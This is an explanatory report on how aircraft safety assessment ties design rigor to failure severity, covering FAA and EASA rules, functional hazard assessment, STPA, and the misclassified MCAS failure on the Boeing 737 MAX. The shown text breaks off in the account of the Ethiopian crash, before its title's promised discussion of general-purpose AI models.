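# How aircraft safety assessment sets the rigor required of each component, and what this implies for general-purpose AI models

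## The safety rules for aircraft systems and the problem of design errors

In a system safety assessment, the manufacturer of a new civil aircraft works out how its equipment could go wrong, how bad the result would be, and how much care the design of each part therefore needs. Regulators in the United States and Europe expect this assessment before they certify a large airplane. It starts from what the aircraft must do and works down to individual pieces of software and electronics, so that a program whose errors could destroy the aircraft gets far more scrutiny than one whose errors would interrupt a film in the cabin. Nobody can set the level of rigor a component requires until they know its role. Developers of general-purpose AI models, however, build and release a model that can do many kinds of task before most of its uses appear. How far the aviation method can help with these models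 depends on how it works, and on why engineers needed a separate way to deal with design mistakes, as opposed to parts that break.

### Functions, systems and items

A function is a job that the aircraft or one of its systems has to do, however it is done. Slowing the aircraft on the ground, for example, is a function shared by the wheel brakes, the ground spoilers (panels on the wing that rise after touchdown and put the aircraft's weight onto its wheels) and usually the engines' thrust reversers.

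The US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), gives its main guidance on the subject in advisory circular AC 25.1309-1B, *System Design and Analysis* (2024). The circular describes a system as a defined combination of subsystems, equipment, items or elements that performs one or more functions. Equipment is something a mechanic can install and remove, such as the computer that controls the brakes. It contains items, which are the hardware and software elements at the lowest level of the design. In the brake computer, these are the program that calculates brake pressure and perhaps a programmable chip that reads wheel speed.

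Functions and systems do not match one to one. The FAA gives the example of a broken hydraulic line in the brake system. If the failure only lengthens the stop, it falls under a separate brake rule, which allows a single failure to at most double the braked stopping distance. If it also affects the ground spoilers, the general rule on system safety applies. An engineer who studied only the brakes could miss the effect on the spoilers.

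### Severity classes and allowed probabilities

The general rule is section 25.1309 of Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations (14 CFR 25.1309). It belongs to part 25, the US airworthiness standards for transport category airplanes, such as airliners. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has a corresponding rule in its code, CS-25.

Both rules concern failure conditions. A failure condition is a state that affects the airplane or people and that one or more failures or errors cause or contribute to. Engineers assess it for a specific phase of flight and environment. A stuck valve that disables the brakes causes one failure condition during a slow taxi to the gate and a different one just after touchdown on a short, wet runway. The FAA sorts failure conditions into five classes by severity and links each class to a probability.

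| Severity class | Typical effects | Allowed probability | Average per flight hour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No safety effect | Inconvenience to passengers, no extra work for the pilots | No requirement | No requirement |
| Minor | Slight loss of safety margin, slight extra workload, some discomfort | Probable | On the order of 10⁻³ or less |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin or rise in workload, distress and possibly injuries | Remote | On the order of 10⁻⁵ or less |
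| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin, pilots too overloaded to rely on, serious or fatal injury to a few people other than the flight crew | Extremely remote | On the order of 10⁻⁷ or less |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with loss of the airplane | Extremely improbable | On the order of 10⁻⁹ or less |

An engineer normally calculates the average probability per flight hour by taking the chance that the failure condition arises on a flight of typical length and dividing it by that length in hours. For minor failure conditions the figure is only a reference, and nobody has to prove it. The phrase "on the order of" allows some leeway, since failure-rate data for components are rarely precise. For the two strictest limits, the FAA may accept a calculated value three times the limit.

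The limit of one in a billion per flight hour goes back to Concorde. In the 1960s the British civil aviation authority put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours, and roughly estimated that a tenth of them came from hazards in the design of aircraft systems. That left 10⁻⁷ per hour for all such hazards. Analyzing every hazard to check the total was impractical, so the authority assumed that an airplane has no more than a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share, 10⁻⁹ per hour. The FAA keeps this limit because airplanes that followed it and the rest of the guidance have had an acceptable record in service, but it warns against treating the limit as a goal for accident rates.

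Section 25.1309 also forbids any single failure from causing a catastrophic failure condition, even if the condition meets the 10⁻⁹ requirement. The designer must assume that any one component or connection may fail on any flight, however unlikely that is, and must ensure that the result is not catastrophic. There is a narrow exception for a failure so implausible that any experienced person would agree it would not occur, but the FAA does not let applicants use probabilities to argue that a failure qualifies.

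Designers usually achieve very low failure probabilities through redundancy. Suppose two computers can each do a job alone, and each breaks down about once in a million flight hours. If the breakdowns are independent, the chance that both break down in a given hour is about 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶, or 10⁻¹².

The margin shrinks if one computer can fail unnoticed, which the FAA calls a latent failure. If the failure can stay hidden until an overhaul at 10,000 hours, then just before the overhaul there is about a one in a hundred chance that this computer has already failed. The chance that it has failed and the other computer fails in the next hour is about 10⁻⁸, ten times the limit. One method the FAA accepts for limiting latent failures is to keep the failure rate, multiplied by the time the failure can stay hidden, to no more than 1/1000. In this example, that means checking the computer every 1,000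 hours, which brings the chance of losing both back to 10⁻⁹.

### Why the numbers do not fit design errors

These calculations depend on an observed failure rate and on the two computers failing independently. Parts that wear out, crack or burn meet both conditions reasonably well. Manufacturers have records of how often a type of valve sticks, and two valves seldom stick in the same hour unless something has damaged both.

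The FAA uses the term "development error" for a mistake in requirements, design or implementation. An error may cause a failure, but the FAA does not count it as one. Suppose the two computers run the same program, and the program mishandles a rare combination of sensor readings. Both computers have had the mistake since delivery, so when that combination occurs, they give the same wrong answer at the same moment, and the figure of 10⁻¹² does not apply.

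The FAA lists errors in requirements, design and implementation among the possible causes of common-cause failure, along with localized fires and fluid contamination. It also treats a set of failures as a single failure unless the applicant can show that they are independent. One programming mistake can therefore violate the single-failure rule even if every system on the airplane is duplicated.

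Faulty software arguably does have a failure rate, which is the rate at which the airplane meets the conditions that trigger the mistake. But that rate is hard to measure. Directly observing that a program fails no more than once in a billion hours would require running it for something like a billion hours in conditions that match real flights, which would take over 100,000 years on a single computer. Correcting the program would then put the results from the earlier hours in doubt.

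The FAA applies its probability figures only to contributors that are "statistically controllable". It also does not consider it feasible to quantify the errors of pilots and mechanics. It exempts certain evacuation equipment, including emergency lighting, from the probability rules because evacuations vary too much for anyone to determine a probability. For that equipment, it requires particular design features or reliability demonstrations instead.

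Manufacturers traditionally dealt with design errors by exhaustive testing and direct inspection, which may still be enough for a simple system with few functions and few connections. These methods are inadequate for complex and integrated systems, either because nobody can determine all the states that a system and those connected to it can be in, or because too many tests would be needed. For example, a unit with 100 on-off inputs has 2¹⁰⁰ possible input combinations, about 10³⁰. Testing them all at a billion per second would take about 40 trillion years, and if the unit has a memory, the order of the inputs matters as well.

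Integration makes the first obstacle worse. Functions that used to run in separate boxes now depend heavily on one another, and the FAA's *Q1 2026 Transport Airplane Issues List* (2026) warns that a failure that would once have had limited effect may now cascade into other systems.

The FAA accepts development assurance in place of exhaustive testing. Development assurance is planned, systematic work that gives adequate confidence that the developers have found and corrected the errors in requirements, design and implementation. The developer identifies all the requirements, including those that arise only from interactions between systems, checks that they are complete and correct, and verifies that the design meets them. Part of the case for this work came from a working group of the FAA's rulemaking advisory committee, which raised the concern in 1998 that techniques suited to conventional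 systems might not adequately cover complex, software-based ones.

How rigorous the work must be depends on how severe the effects could be if the system malfunctioned or stopped working. Severity also sets the requirement for part failures, but that requirement is a numerical target, while the one for design errors is for effort and evidence. The manufacturer ends up with a record of reviews, analyses and tests but no measured error rate, so the belief that more rigor leaves fewer errors needs separate evidence. The FAA also requires applicants to follow fail-safe design, so that the airplane can contain a fault caused by an error the process missed.

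Scaling rigor to severity also depends on someone being able to foresee the effects of a malfunction. This can be straightforward even when a system's inner workings are hard to understand. The FAA's example is a predictive windshear system, which warns pilots of sudden wind changes ahead. Its software and interfaces may be complex, but only a few things can go wrong: false alerts, misleading information, or loss of the ability to predict windshear.

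### The family of documents

Only section 25.1309 is law. AC 25.1309-1B describes one acceptable way to comply with it, and a manufacturer may propose another. Most of the working detail is in industry standards. Aerospace Recommended Practice (ARP) 4754, from the standards body SAE International, covers the development of whole aircraft and their systems. This includes checking that the requirements are the right ones (validation) and that the finished design meets them (verification). ARP4761, also from SAE, describes the methods of safety analysis, including the functional hazard assessment, which lists the ways each function can fail, and fault tree analysis, which traces an unwanted event back to the combinations of failures that could cause it.

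Individual items are developed under DO-178C for software and DO-254 for electronic hardware, both from RTCA, another US standards organization. The FAA addresses these standards and ARP4754 in separate circulars: AC 20-174 for ARP4754, AC 20-115D for DO-178 and AC 20-152A for DO-254. It recognizes the methods of ARP4761, when an applicant applies them correctly, in AC 25.1309-1B itself. The European standards body EUROCAE publishes ED-79 as the counterpart to ARP4754 and ED-135 as the counterpart to ARP4761.

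The rule is older than the standards, and its main criteria date from 1970. On 7 September 1982 the FAA issued the first circular, AC 25.1309-1, which took over most of the British probabilities but classified functions only as non-essential, essential or critical. The FAA revised it in 1988. ARP4754 came out in November 1996, according to Patmos Engineering's *ARP 4754A Introduction*, and ARP4761 came out the same year. SAE International replaced ARP4754 with *ARP4754A Guidelines for Development of Civil Aircraft and Systems* (2010), which the FAA accepted in September 2011.

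Europe then changed its rule before the United States did. EASA included an advisory group's proposed changes in the first issue of CS-25 in October 2003. The FAA made the corresponding changes to the American rule in *System Safety Assessments* (2024), a final rule that took effect on 26 September 2024 as Amendment 25-152. One reason the FAA gave was that modern aircraft systems are much more integrated than those of 1970, so separate requirements for separate systems could leave a hazard uncovered. The amendment added the hazardous class to the American rule and tightened the treatment of latent failures. The FAA issued the revised circular with the amendment. The circular also carries out a 2020 instruction from Congress, given after the two Boeing 737 MAX accidents, on documenting failure modes and pilot response times.

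### The 2023 editions and their standing

By then SAE International had revised the industry standards again, publishing *ARP4754B Guidelines for Development of Civil Aircraft and Systems* (2023) and ARP4761A on 20 December 2023. Jama Software's *ARP4754B Explained*, a guide from a company that sells requirements-management tools to the industry, reports that ARP4754B keeps the general principles for assigning levels, while the detailed procedure for assigning them to functions and items has moved to ARP4761A. A manufacturer now needs both documents to justify a level.

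Some passages of ARP4754B evidently needed explaining, since SAE International issued a clarification notice in June 2026 (*AIR4757 ARP4754B Clarification Notice*, 2026). The notice contains recommendations, not regulatory requirements. EUROCAE published a notice for the European edition, ED-79B, in the same month (EUROCAE, *New Publication*, 2026).

Formal recognition is incomplete on both sides of the Atlantic. In the United States, the FAA accepts ARP4754A by name in AC 20-174, *Development of Civil Aircraft and Systems* (2011). Jama Software found that the circular had still not been revised in September 2026. The three drafts in the FAA's *Aircraft Certification Service (AIR) Draft Advisory Circulars (ACs) Open for Comment*, with comments due that December, cover other subjects.

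Elsewhere the FAA tends to favor the new editions. In AC 25.1309-1B, it lists ARP4754 and ARP4761 without revision letters and asks readers to use the latest version. In its March 2026 issues list, it states that for airplanes under Amendment 25-152 or later, AC 20-174 "addresses required aspects of ARP4754B". The statement appears under a single avionics topic, the failure modes of integrated flight decks, and does not specify which aspects are required. It is some evidence that the FAA accepts the new edition in practice, but much weaker evidence than a revised circular would be.

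EASA has been more explicit, though in a weaker kind of document, the certification memorandum *Development Assurance Considerations in Product Certification* (17 December 2024). It covers large airplanes among other products, and EASA describes it as guidance on a structured approach such as the one in ED-79B and ARP4754B. According to a Jama Software guide, the memorandum names ED-79B as the standard that EASA currently recognizes, but EASA issues such memoranda for information and does not count them as formally adopted means of compliance. According to the same guide, EASA has taken firmer steps for some other products, recognizing the new edition for high-risk drones in February 2025 and allowing it for certain approved equipment that September. A manufacturer of a large airplane that wants to use the 2023 editions still has to settle this with the authority while planning the program.

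## How functional hazard assessment classifies failure conditions

Severity classes come from the functional hazard assessment (FHA), in which a team lists what the aircraft must do, works out how each function could fail, and ranks the effects by severity. The team starts before the detailed safety analysis and revises its work as the design develops. It needs people who know how the aircraft will fly and what its crew will face, but it does not yet need failure rates or finished hardware. Wasson, Neogi and colleagues (2022) call the process "structured brainstorming" in their NASA report, *Functional Hazard Assessment for the eVTOL Aircraft Supporting Urban Air Mobility (UAM)*. The report works through parts of an FHA for an electric air taxi and includes the false starts, so it shows better than a standard could how the work is done.

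### The steps

The team begins with a list of functions, usually adapting an existing list to the new aircraft. ARP4761 contains a generic list, and established manufacturers keep private ones from earlier programs. The team then breaks each function into smaller ones.

For each function, the team then considers four types of failure: complete loss, partial loss, incorrect operation (for example, too weakly, too late or on one side only), and activation without a command. The team considers each case both with and without a warning to the crew. Some combinations make little sense. For example, Wasson and colleagues had trouble imagining what a delay would mean for a seat belt.

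Next the team specifies the flight phase and the conditions. ARP4761 calls for separate entries wherever the effects or the class change from one phase to another. In a working table in the NASA report, for example, analysts rated an air taxi's inability to climb as having no safety effect at takeoff, because the aircraft stays on the pad. They rated the same failure minor during the climb to cruising height, major in cruise, hazardous during a maneuver to avoid a collision, and catastrophic just before touchdown, when the pilot may need to abandon the landing.

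Weather, runway condition and the distance to an alternate airport can also make a failure worse. The FAA expects the applicant to combine such factors only if they are likely to occur together.

The team then describes how each failure condition affects the aircraft, the crew, the other occupants and, where relevant, people nearby, such as a mechanic standing next to a door that moves unexpectedly. If the effects are complex, the team may need tests or simulation to confirm them. The worst effect determines the severity class, whether or not regulations require the equipment. The FAA notes that a transponder, which is mandatory, may have only minor failure conditions, while an optional automatic flight system may have catastrophic ones.

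Finally, the team records its assumptions, especially those about the pilots. The FAA lets an applicant choose a less severe class on the grounds that the crew would notice the problem and deal with it, but crew action may not substitute for sound design. The applicant must then check that the crew can detect the problem and has time to act, and consider what happens if it reacts late or not at all.

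### Slowing the aircraft on the ground

The table applies these steps to one function of an airliner. The classes are illustrative, and a real applicant would have to agree on them with the authority.

| Failure condition | Warning to crew | Phase | Effect on aircraft, crew and occupants | Class |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Total loss | No | Landing | The pilots discover the loss after touchdown, and the aircraft leaves the end of the runway at high speed | Catastrophic |
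| Total loss | Yes, in flight | Landing | The pilots divert to a very long runway, alert rescue crews and prepare the cabin; the aircraft may still run off the end slowly | Hazardous |
| Total loss | No | Slow taxi near the gate | The aircraft rolls into a vehicle or building, possibly injuring people | Major |
| Total loss | Yes | Slow taxi in open space | The pilots steer clear of obstacles, let the aircraft roll to a stop and call a tug | Minor |
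| Partial loss | Yes, in flight | Landing | The pilots choose a longer runway and stop on it, with a significant rise in workload | Major |
| Wrong operation: much more slowing force on one side | No | Landing, at high speed | The aircraft swerves off the side of the runway | Catastrophic |
| Uncommanded operation | No | Takeoff, when already too fast to stop | The aircraft can neither lift off nor stop on the remaining runway | Catastrophic |

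The same equipment failure could cause both conditions in the first two rows. Their classes differ because the warning gives the pilots time to choose a runway. The warning must therefore be reliable too. Suppose the announced loss just meets the limit for a hazardous failure condition, 10⁻⁷ per flight hour. The unannounced loss must meet 10⁻⁹, so the warning may be unavailable no more than about one time in a hundred, provided it fails independently of the equipment it monitors. No single failure may disable both the equipment and its warning.

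The FAA treats the loss of a warning as a separate failure condition and considers it major unless the applicant shows otherwise. It also wants applicants to assess false warnings. A false warning could lead the crew to divert unnecessarily.

The last row resembles a requirement that the MIT engineer Nancy Leveson quotes as an example in *Applying Systems Thinking to Safety Requirements*. Under that requirement, the brakes on all wheels must not come on by themselves after V1 (the speed beyond which the pilots are committed to taking off) more than 5 × 10⁻⁹ times per flight. For a five-hour flight, this equals 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, the usual limit for a catastrophic failure condition.

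### Passing results between the aircraft and its systems

The table is an aircraft-level FHA because its entries would hold whether the aircraft slowed down with wheel brakes, reversed thrust or some other method. A system-level FHA covers the functions of one chosen system and takes its design into account. For a brake system, these functions might include applying pressure, preventing skids, holding the parked aircraft still and reporting faults. The severity of a failure still depends on what happens to the whole aircraft.

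Two preliminary assessments connect these levels to each other and to the equipment below. In the preliminary aircraft safety assessment, engineers work out which combinations of failures in the proposed systems could cause each aircraft-level failure condition. For slowing the aircraft, they might require that no single failure disable both the brakes and the spoilers, and limit how often all wheel braking may be lost without warning. The brake team uses these requirements in its own FHA. It then carries out a preliminary system safety assessment to check the proposed brake design, often with fault trees, and set requirements for the equipment and items inside.

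Teams working on individual systems also have to report their findings to the aircraft-level engineers. If the brake team finds that its computer draws power from the same source as the spoilers, those engineers may have to revise the combinations of failures they consider. The FAA warns that failure conditions that are only minor or major in each system may be hazardous or catastrophic together. It accepts separate FHAs for each system where functions and systems match closely and interact simply. For more integrated designs, it wants a top-down assessment of the whole airplane and a search for shared resources. Once the systems exist, engineers use a final system safety assessment to check whether they meet the FHA's objectives.

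### NASA's assessment of an electric air taxi

Wasson and colleagues wanted to show newcomers to aviation how to begin an assessment when no earlier aircraft of the same kind exists. More than 200 designs for electric vertical-takeoff aircraft were in development, but none had yet set a precedent for certification. The team invented a typical design with wings for forward flight and six to eight independently controlled rotors. It carried a pilot and up to four passengers on trips of up to 50 nautical miles over a large city.

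The analysts divided the flight into eight phases. Two of these were the transitions between hovering and wing-borne flight, where the risks change. They made collision avoidance a separate phase because they expected crowded airspace and wanted to make sure they examined it.

Six people from technical and regulatory backgrounds considered more than twenty source documents and met several times before they settled on four top-level functions: aviate, navigate, communicate and transport. The first three are standard for any aircraft. The group added the fourth because this aircraft exists to carry people or cargo. They tried a fifth, managing the digital systems, but dropped it because monitoring tasks fitted more easily under the functions they served. In the group's view, there is no single correct breakdown, and a useful one helps the team find hazards.

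They then worked through selected aircraft-level failures and wrote a short story about each to see what else might go wrong. Loss of propulsion during a transition proved the hardest. They classed it as catastrophic because the aircraft is unstable at that point and a fall from all but a very low height would probably kill people. A winged aircraft in forward flight might glide, and a helicopter can use the energy stored in its main rotor to land without power, but the small rotors of these aircraft generally cannot store enough. The analysts found no industry agreement on adequate protection. They rejected parachutes as the main protection because a parachute addresses neither the cause of the failure nor the danger to people below.

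Having many rotors doesn't prevent every loss of control. In one of the stories, corrupted data leave six rotor controllers working from different values, and the aircraft loses control despite having spare rotors. The unfinished working table also shows that the analysts were sometimes unsure. One entry gives the class as "Major?", another ranges from minor to catastrophic, and in a third the analysts noted that the protection will depend on how the aircraft makes the transition.

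### How much depends on judgment

Some classes in the NASA exercise changed with the operating environment. Analysts traditionally rate loss of radio communication as major because every pilot and controller knows the procedures for handling it. Wasson and colleagues raised it to hazardous for air taxis over cities, even though the radio could be identical, because no such procedures existed there yet.

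Analysts must also decide how far to follow a chain of events. In another of the stories, an air taxi loses contact with air traffic control while the controller is helping its pilot avoid another aircraft. The pilot makes a reasonable turn that brings the two aircraft closer together, and they nearly collide. Wasson and colleagues still did not rate the radio failure as catastrophic, because they counted only consequences one event away from the failure.

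Elsewhere in the report, that rule led the analysts to rate wrong motor commands in the transition phase as hazardous when the computer calculates or sends them, and as catastrophic only when the motors act on them. Yet a wrong command produces wrong thrust unless something intercepts it. If a manufacturer set the rigor for the software from the hazardous rating, the software might get less scrutiny than the motors it controls. The FAA includes consequential effects in its definition of a failure condition, so an airliner team would probably have to trace the wrong command through to the crash.

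Experienced regulators have disagreed about how to classify even familiar failures. The Certification Authorities for Transport Airplanes (CATA), a group of the Brazilian, Canadian, European and US regulators, spent years working on how to classify failures that make an aircraft leave the runway. EASA used a scale based on the aircraft's speed as it leaves the runway. Under FAA policy, an uncontrolled departure was catastrophic at about 30 knots or more and hazardous below that, unless the applicant could justify another class. Under that policy, the warning in the second row of the table above lowers the class only if the aircraft overruns at less than about 30 knots.

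Manufacturers complained that the FAA's approach was excessive, given how few runway departures had been associated with system failures. The regulators took up the issue in December 2017 and released an agreed practice, CATA's *Runway Excursion Hazard Classification* (2024), in November 2024. They settled several differences by choosing the more cautious option. For example, they count a departure from the moment the first landing gear leaves the runway, because nobody can be sure that the pilots will keep control after that.

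CATA acknowledges that the outcome depends on what lies beyond the runway, such as grass or a sea wall. The authorities do not ask applicants to consider this, because nobody could analyze every airport. A severity class is therefore partly a convention about which outcome to assume. This makes classes more consistent between manufacturers, but a particular accident can still be better or worse than the assumed outcome.

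### Whether the list of functions can be complete

A team cannot classify a failure of a function that it has not listed. The FAA relies on experienced engineering judgment and early discussions with the authority to make the list of failure conditions complete. The NASA exercise gives some reason for caution, because the analysts' first list of functions omitted "maintain separation" from other aircraft and keeping the pilot aware of the situation, despite all their preparation. They noticed both omissions only when they wrote the story about the lost radio.

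In another story, an air taxi lands on the wrong pad and narrowly misses maintenance workers. The people who run the landing site are responsible for keeping others off the pad. The aircraft's designer does not control the site, so the analysts could only note the hazard for someone else to address.

Wasson and colleagues suggest watching for when new items stop appearing, though they add that "in theory, we are never done". This is a sensible way to decide when to stop, but it is weak evidence of completeness, because a team may have run out of ideas. A manufacturer of conventional airliners is in a better position because its lists draw on decades of accidents and service problems. That advantage shrinks as the aircraft or its surroundings become less familiar.

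### Accidents in which nothing has failed

The four prompts of an FHA all concern ways a function can go wrong. Leveson argues that safety engineers have traditionally seen accidents as chains of failures and written requirements, such as the one for uncommanded braking, in terms of reliability. But an aircraft can also get into danger when every part works as specified.

Software might keep the spoilers and thrust reversers locked until the wheels spin, so that they cannot deploy in flight. On a flooded runway, the tires may slide over the water without spinning up, so the spoilers and reversers stay locked. The aircraft does not slow down, even though the sensors, computers and spoilers all work as specified.

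Leveson's alternative, systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), examines how the aircraft is controlled. Analysts first name the losses they want to prevent and the hazardous states that could lead to them. They then draw the aircraft as a set of controllers, including pilots and software, with the commands each gives and the feedback it receives. For each command, they ask when it would be dangerous to give it, withhold it, give it at the wrong time, stop it too soon, or continue it too long. Finally, they look for reasons a controller might act in these dangerous ways. For the flooded runway, they would ask when it is dangerous to withhold the command to deploy the spoilers, and why the software might withhold it.

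An FHA would probably list the outcome, since the table already includes unannounced loss of the ability to slow down on landing, whatever the cause. It is less likely to reveal the cause. The FAA expects an FHA to consider how systems that are working normally respond to unusual outside conditions, and the flawed requirement for the spoilers would count as a development error, so the aviation process formally covers the flooded runway. Critics doubt that it leads engineers to think of such a case in time.

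In a report released through MIT, researchers used STPA to repeat the wheel brake analysis that ARP4761 gives as an example. They concluded that the original had omitted hazards, particularly ones involving software, human factors and operations. Their conclusion appears in a mailing-list post, *A comparison of STPA and ARP 4761*. A related paper, *A Comparison of SAE ARP 4761 and STPA Safety Assessment Processes*, argues from the same example that the ARP 4761 process has limited effectiveness for complex, software-intensive aircraft.

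Replying on the same mailing list in *A comparison of STPA and ARP 4761*, Ladkin (2014) accepted that repeating a worked example is a standard way to compare methods, but warned against generalizing too far from it. An example in a standard is meant to teach the procedure, and a manufacturer's full assessment should go deeper. Ladkin still agreed with the critics that engineers have to do better than the traditional methods.

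Stronger evidence comes from an FAA-sponsored project described in *Evaluation of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for Improving Aviation Safety* (Thomas and Van Houdt, 2024). Specialists from the FAA, EASA, NASA, the Brazilian regulator and the International Civil Aviation Organization learned STPA and applied it to real systems that had already gone through the standard process. More than 80 percent of them had worked in certification and safety assessment. The organizers then compared their findings with problems that had emerged in service, which the participants had not known about. The participants had found real flaws that earlier teams had overlooked. Most also thought STPA would be more reliable than current practice at catching the problems of the Boeing 737 MAX, whose MCAS software moved the tail surface automatically. They recommended adding STPA to modern safety assessment.

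These results deserve some weight because the systems were real and the later problems provided an outside check. But the recommendation is less independent than it may look, because Thomas co-wrote the handbook for the method, Van Houdt was one of the project's sponsors, and the conclusions come largely from surveys of people who had just taken the training. A second look by any method might also have found something new. A fairer test would have two equally skilled teams analyze the same system in the same amount of time, each using a different method, and count what each team missed.

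Thomas and Van Houdt also report that a company trying a more powerful method may uncover new concerns, and that it risks extra scrutiny and delay if it shares them with the regulator. The participants saw this disincentive as one reason regulators gain little experience with new methods.

ARP4761A added cascading-effects analysis, in which engineers trace how an initial failure spreads from one system to the others that depend on it. The publisher's public summary, SAE International's *Guidelines for Conducting the Safety Assessment Process on Civil Aircraft, Systems* (2023), does not mention the addition. The analysis should help with failures that look harmless in one system but dangerous across several. However, because it starts from a failure, it does not obviously lead engineers to the flooded runway, where nothing has failed.

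SAE International acknowledges in the same summary that other processes may be equally effective, so a manufacturer could use STPA alongside an FHA or propose it as an alternative. STPA lists unsafe commands and the circumstances that could lead to them, but someone would still have to classify how severe each result could be before deciding how rigorously to develop the software behind the command.

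## How a wrong classification passed through certification on the Boeing 737 MAX

A severity class that is too low weakens every requirement that engineers derive from it, and later steps may not expose the mistake. The Boeing 737 MAX is an unusually well-documented example. On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed near Ejere, Ethiopia, killing all 157. On both flights, false readings from one sensor caused a flight control function called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. During development, Boeing had considered the possibility that MCAS would activate when it should not, but had given that failure a severity class that allowed MCAS to depend on a single sensor.

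### What MCAS did and how it grew

The MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, in redesigned housings that tend to raise the nose when the airplane flies at a high angle of attack (the angle at which the wings meet the oncoming air). Boeing adjusted the airplane's shape and added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to counter this.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) describes how MCAS worked in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019). MCAS operated only when the pilots were flying by hand with the wing flaps retracted. If the measured angle of attack passed a threshold, MCAS tilted the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to lower the nose. The pilots could stop or reverse this with the trim switches on their control wheels. If the measured angle stayed high, MCAS moved the stabilizer again five seconds later.

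Boeing first designed MCAS for high speeds and let it move the stabilizer by at most 0.6 degrees. Flight tests then showed unacceptable behavior near a stall at low speed. In March 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds and raised the limit there to 2.5 degrees, about four times the original. These figures come from the Indonesian final report on the Lion Air crash, KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019). *Flawed Assumptions Pave Path to Disaster* (2019), a post on the engineer's blog Satcom Guru, quotes the report at length.

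After the second crash, the FAA asked a team from its own staff, NASA and nine other aviation authorities to review the certification of the flight controls. The team's report, the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), found that Boeing had added the low-speed values in Revision D of the requirements and certified the airplane with Revision E, but had not updated the system safety assessment after Revision C. Boeing considered high speed the critical case and saw no need for an update.

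### The classes Boeing chose

Boeing classified MCAS failures separately for different parts of the flight envelope, the range of speeds and maneuvers in which an airplane can fly. Airliners spend nearly all their time in the normal envelope, and the operational envelope extends beyond it.

| Failure condition | Part of the envelope | Boeing's class |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MCAS operates when it should not, up to its limit | Normal envelope, overall rating | Major |
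| The same, with the new 2.5-degree limit | Low speed | Minor |
| MCAS operates when it should not | Operational envelope | Hazardous |
| MCAS does not operate when needed | Any | Minor |

The hazardous rating should have required a stronger design. It allows at most 10⁻⁷ failures per flight hour, and Satcom Guru puts the declared failure rate of one angle-of-attack sensor at 10⁻⁵ per hour, a hundred times that limit. But Boeing multiplied the failure probability by 10⁻³, its figure for the chance that the airplane would be outside the normal envelope. MCAS could then malfunction at a rate of up to 10⁻⁴ per hour and still meet the hazardous limit. The major rating, which applied inside the normal envelope, was stricter. Its limit was 10⁻⁵ per hour, which a single sensor could just about meet.

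Boeing took the 10⁻³ figure from an FAA guide to flight testing. The Joint Authorities Technical Review judged that the figure was meant to help choose test cases for an airplane's handling, and that using it to meet the probability requirements of section 25.1309 was not standard practice.

Boeing had also analyzed how angle-of-attack sensor failures would affect the whole airplane, but only for the combination it considered worst, in which one sensor was lost and the other gave a false reading. It had already rated this combination catastrophic, so it did not revise the analysis when it added MCAS. The crashes followed from a milder fault, in which one sensor gave a false reading and the other worked, but MCAS had made that fault much more dangerous. If Boeing had classified the fault's effect as catastrophic, the rule that no single failure may have a catastrophic effect would have prohibited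 the design, however rarely the sensor failed.

### The pilots in the analysis

The major rating depended on the pilots. Boeing told the NTSB that it made four assumptions in its hazard assessments of flight controls on all its models:

- Pilots readily recognize an unwanted control movement and can counter it by moving the controls in the normal way.
- Countering it takes no exceptional skill or strength.
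- Pilots immediately relieve any heavy control force, for example by trimming.
- Pilots follow the emergency procedures they have memorized.

Boeing concluded from these assumptions that repeated activations were no worse than a single one, because the pilots would return the airplane to a balanced state after each.

Boeing also assumed that pilots would respond in about four seconds, taking one to notice the problem and three to react. MCAS moved the stabilizer at 0.27 degrees per second, so the stabilizer would move only a little over one degree before the pilots stopped it. Quadrupling the limit did not worry Boeing's engineers because MCAS needed more than nine seconds to reach 2.5 degrees, and they assumed the pilots would have acted by then.

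The four seconds came from FAA guidance for test pilots, who know which fault is coming and deliberately wait before they respond. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no studies supporting the figure. It cited a NASA study in which working airline pilots took much longer to respond to abnormal events, even ones they expected.

Pilots also had to do more on the MAX than on earlier 737s. On those planes, pulling back on the control column tripped a switch that stopped the stabilizer from pushing the nose down. Satcom Guru points out that MCAS overrode this switch, so pilots had to use the trim switches as well, within the same few seconds. The blog argues that removing this protection should have been enough to raise the class to hazardous.

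Boeing tested its assumptions in a simulator by moving the stabilizer as MCAS would, but it did not simulate the false sensor reading that could trigger MCAS. The test pilots therefore had none of the other warnings that such a reading sets off. The NTSB records that pilots reassessed the hazards in the simulator after the 2016 change and kept the same classes. According to the Indonesian report, however, Boeing never simulated the full 2.5 degrees of movement at low speed, because it reasoned that the stabilizer would not reach that limit in three seconds. Boeing's assumption about the pilots thus determined what it tested, so the tests could not show that the assumption was wrong.

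At least one simulator test gave a contrary result. In 2012, before Boeing raised the limit, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to unwanted operation of MCAS and judged the outcome catastrophic. *Boeing 737 MAX Safe to Fly?* (Hampton and Daniels, 2021) relays this from the US House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* (September 2020).

### What the crews faced

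On the Lion Air airplane, the left sensor read about 20 degrees too high. As the airplane lifted off, the captain's control column began to shake, which warns of an approaching stall. The left and right instruments showed different speeds and altitudes. After the pilots retracted the flaps, MCAS moved the stabilizer for about ten seconds, roughly the time it needed to reach its limit.

The pilots trimmed the nose back up, and MCAS pushed it down again. In the last part of the flight this happened more than 20 times in six minutes, until the pilots no longer fully countered each movement. A different crew had met the same fault on the airplane's previous flight. That crew countered MCAS repeatedly, then switched off the electric trim and landed safely, but needed 3 minutes and 40 seconds to understand the problem.

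The Ethiopian crew knew more than the crew in the first crash, because Boeing and the FAA had since published instructions. They switched off the electric trim, as the procedure required, while the airplane was still badly out of balance. According to Hampton and Daniels, the forces on the tail at that speed made it impossible to turn the backup trim wheel by hand. The crew appears to have switched the electric trim back on, and MCAS activated one last time.

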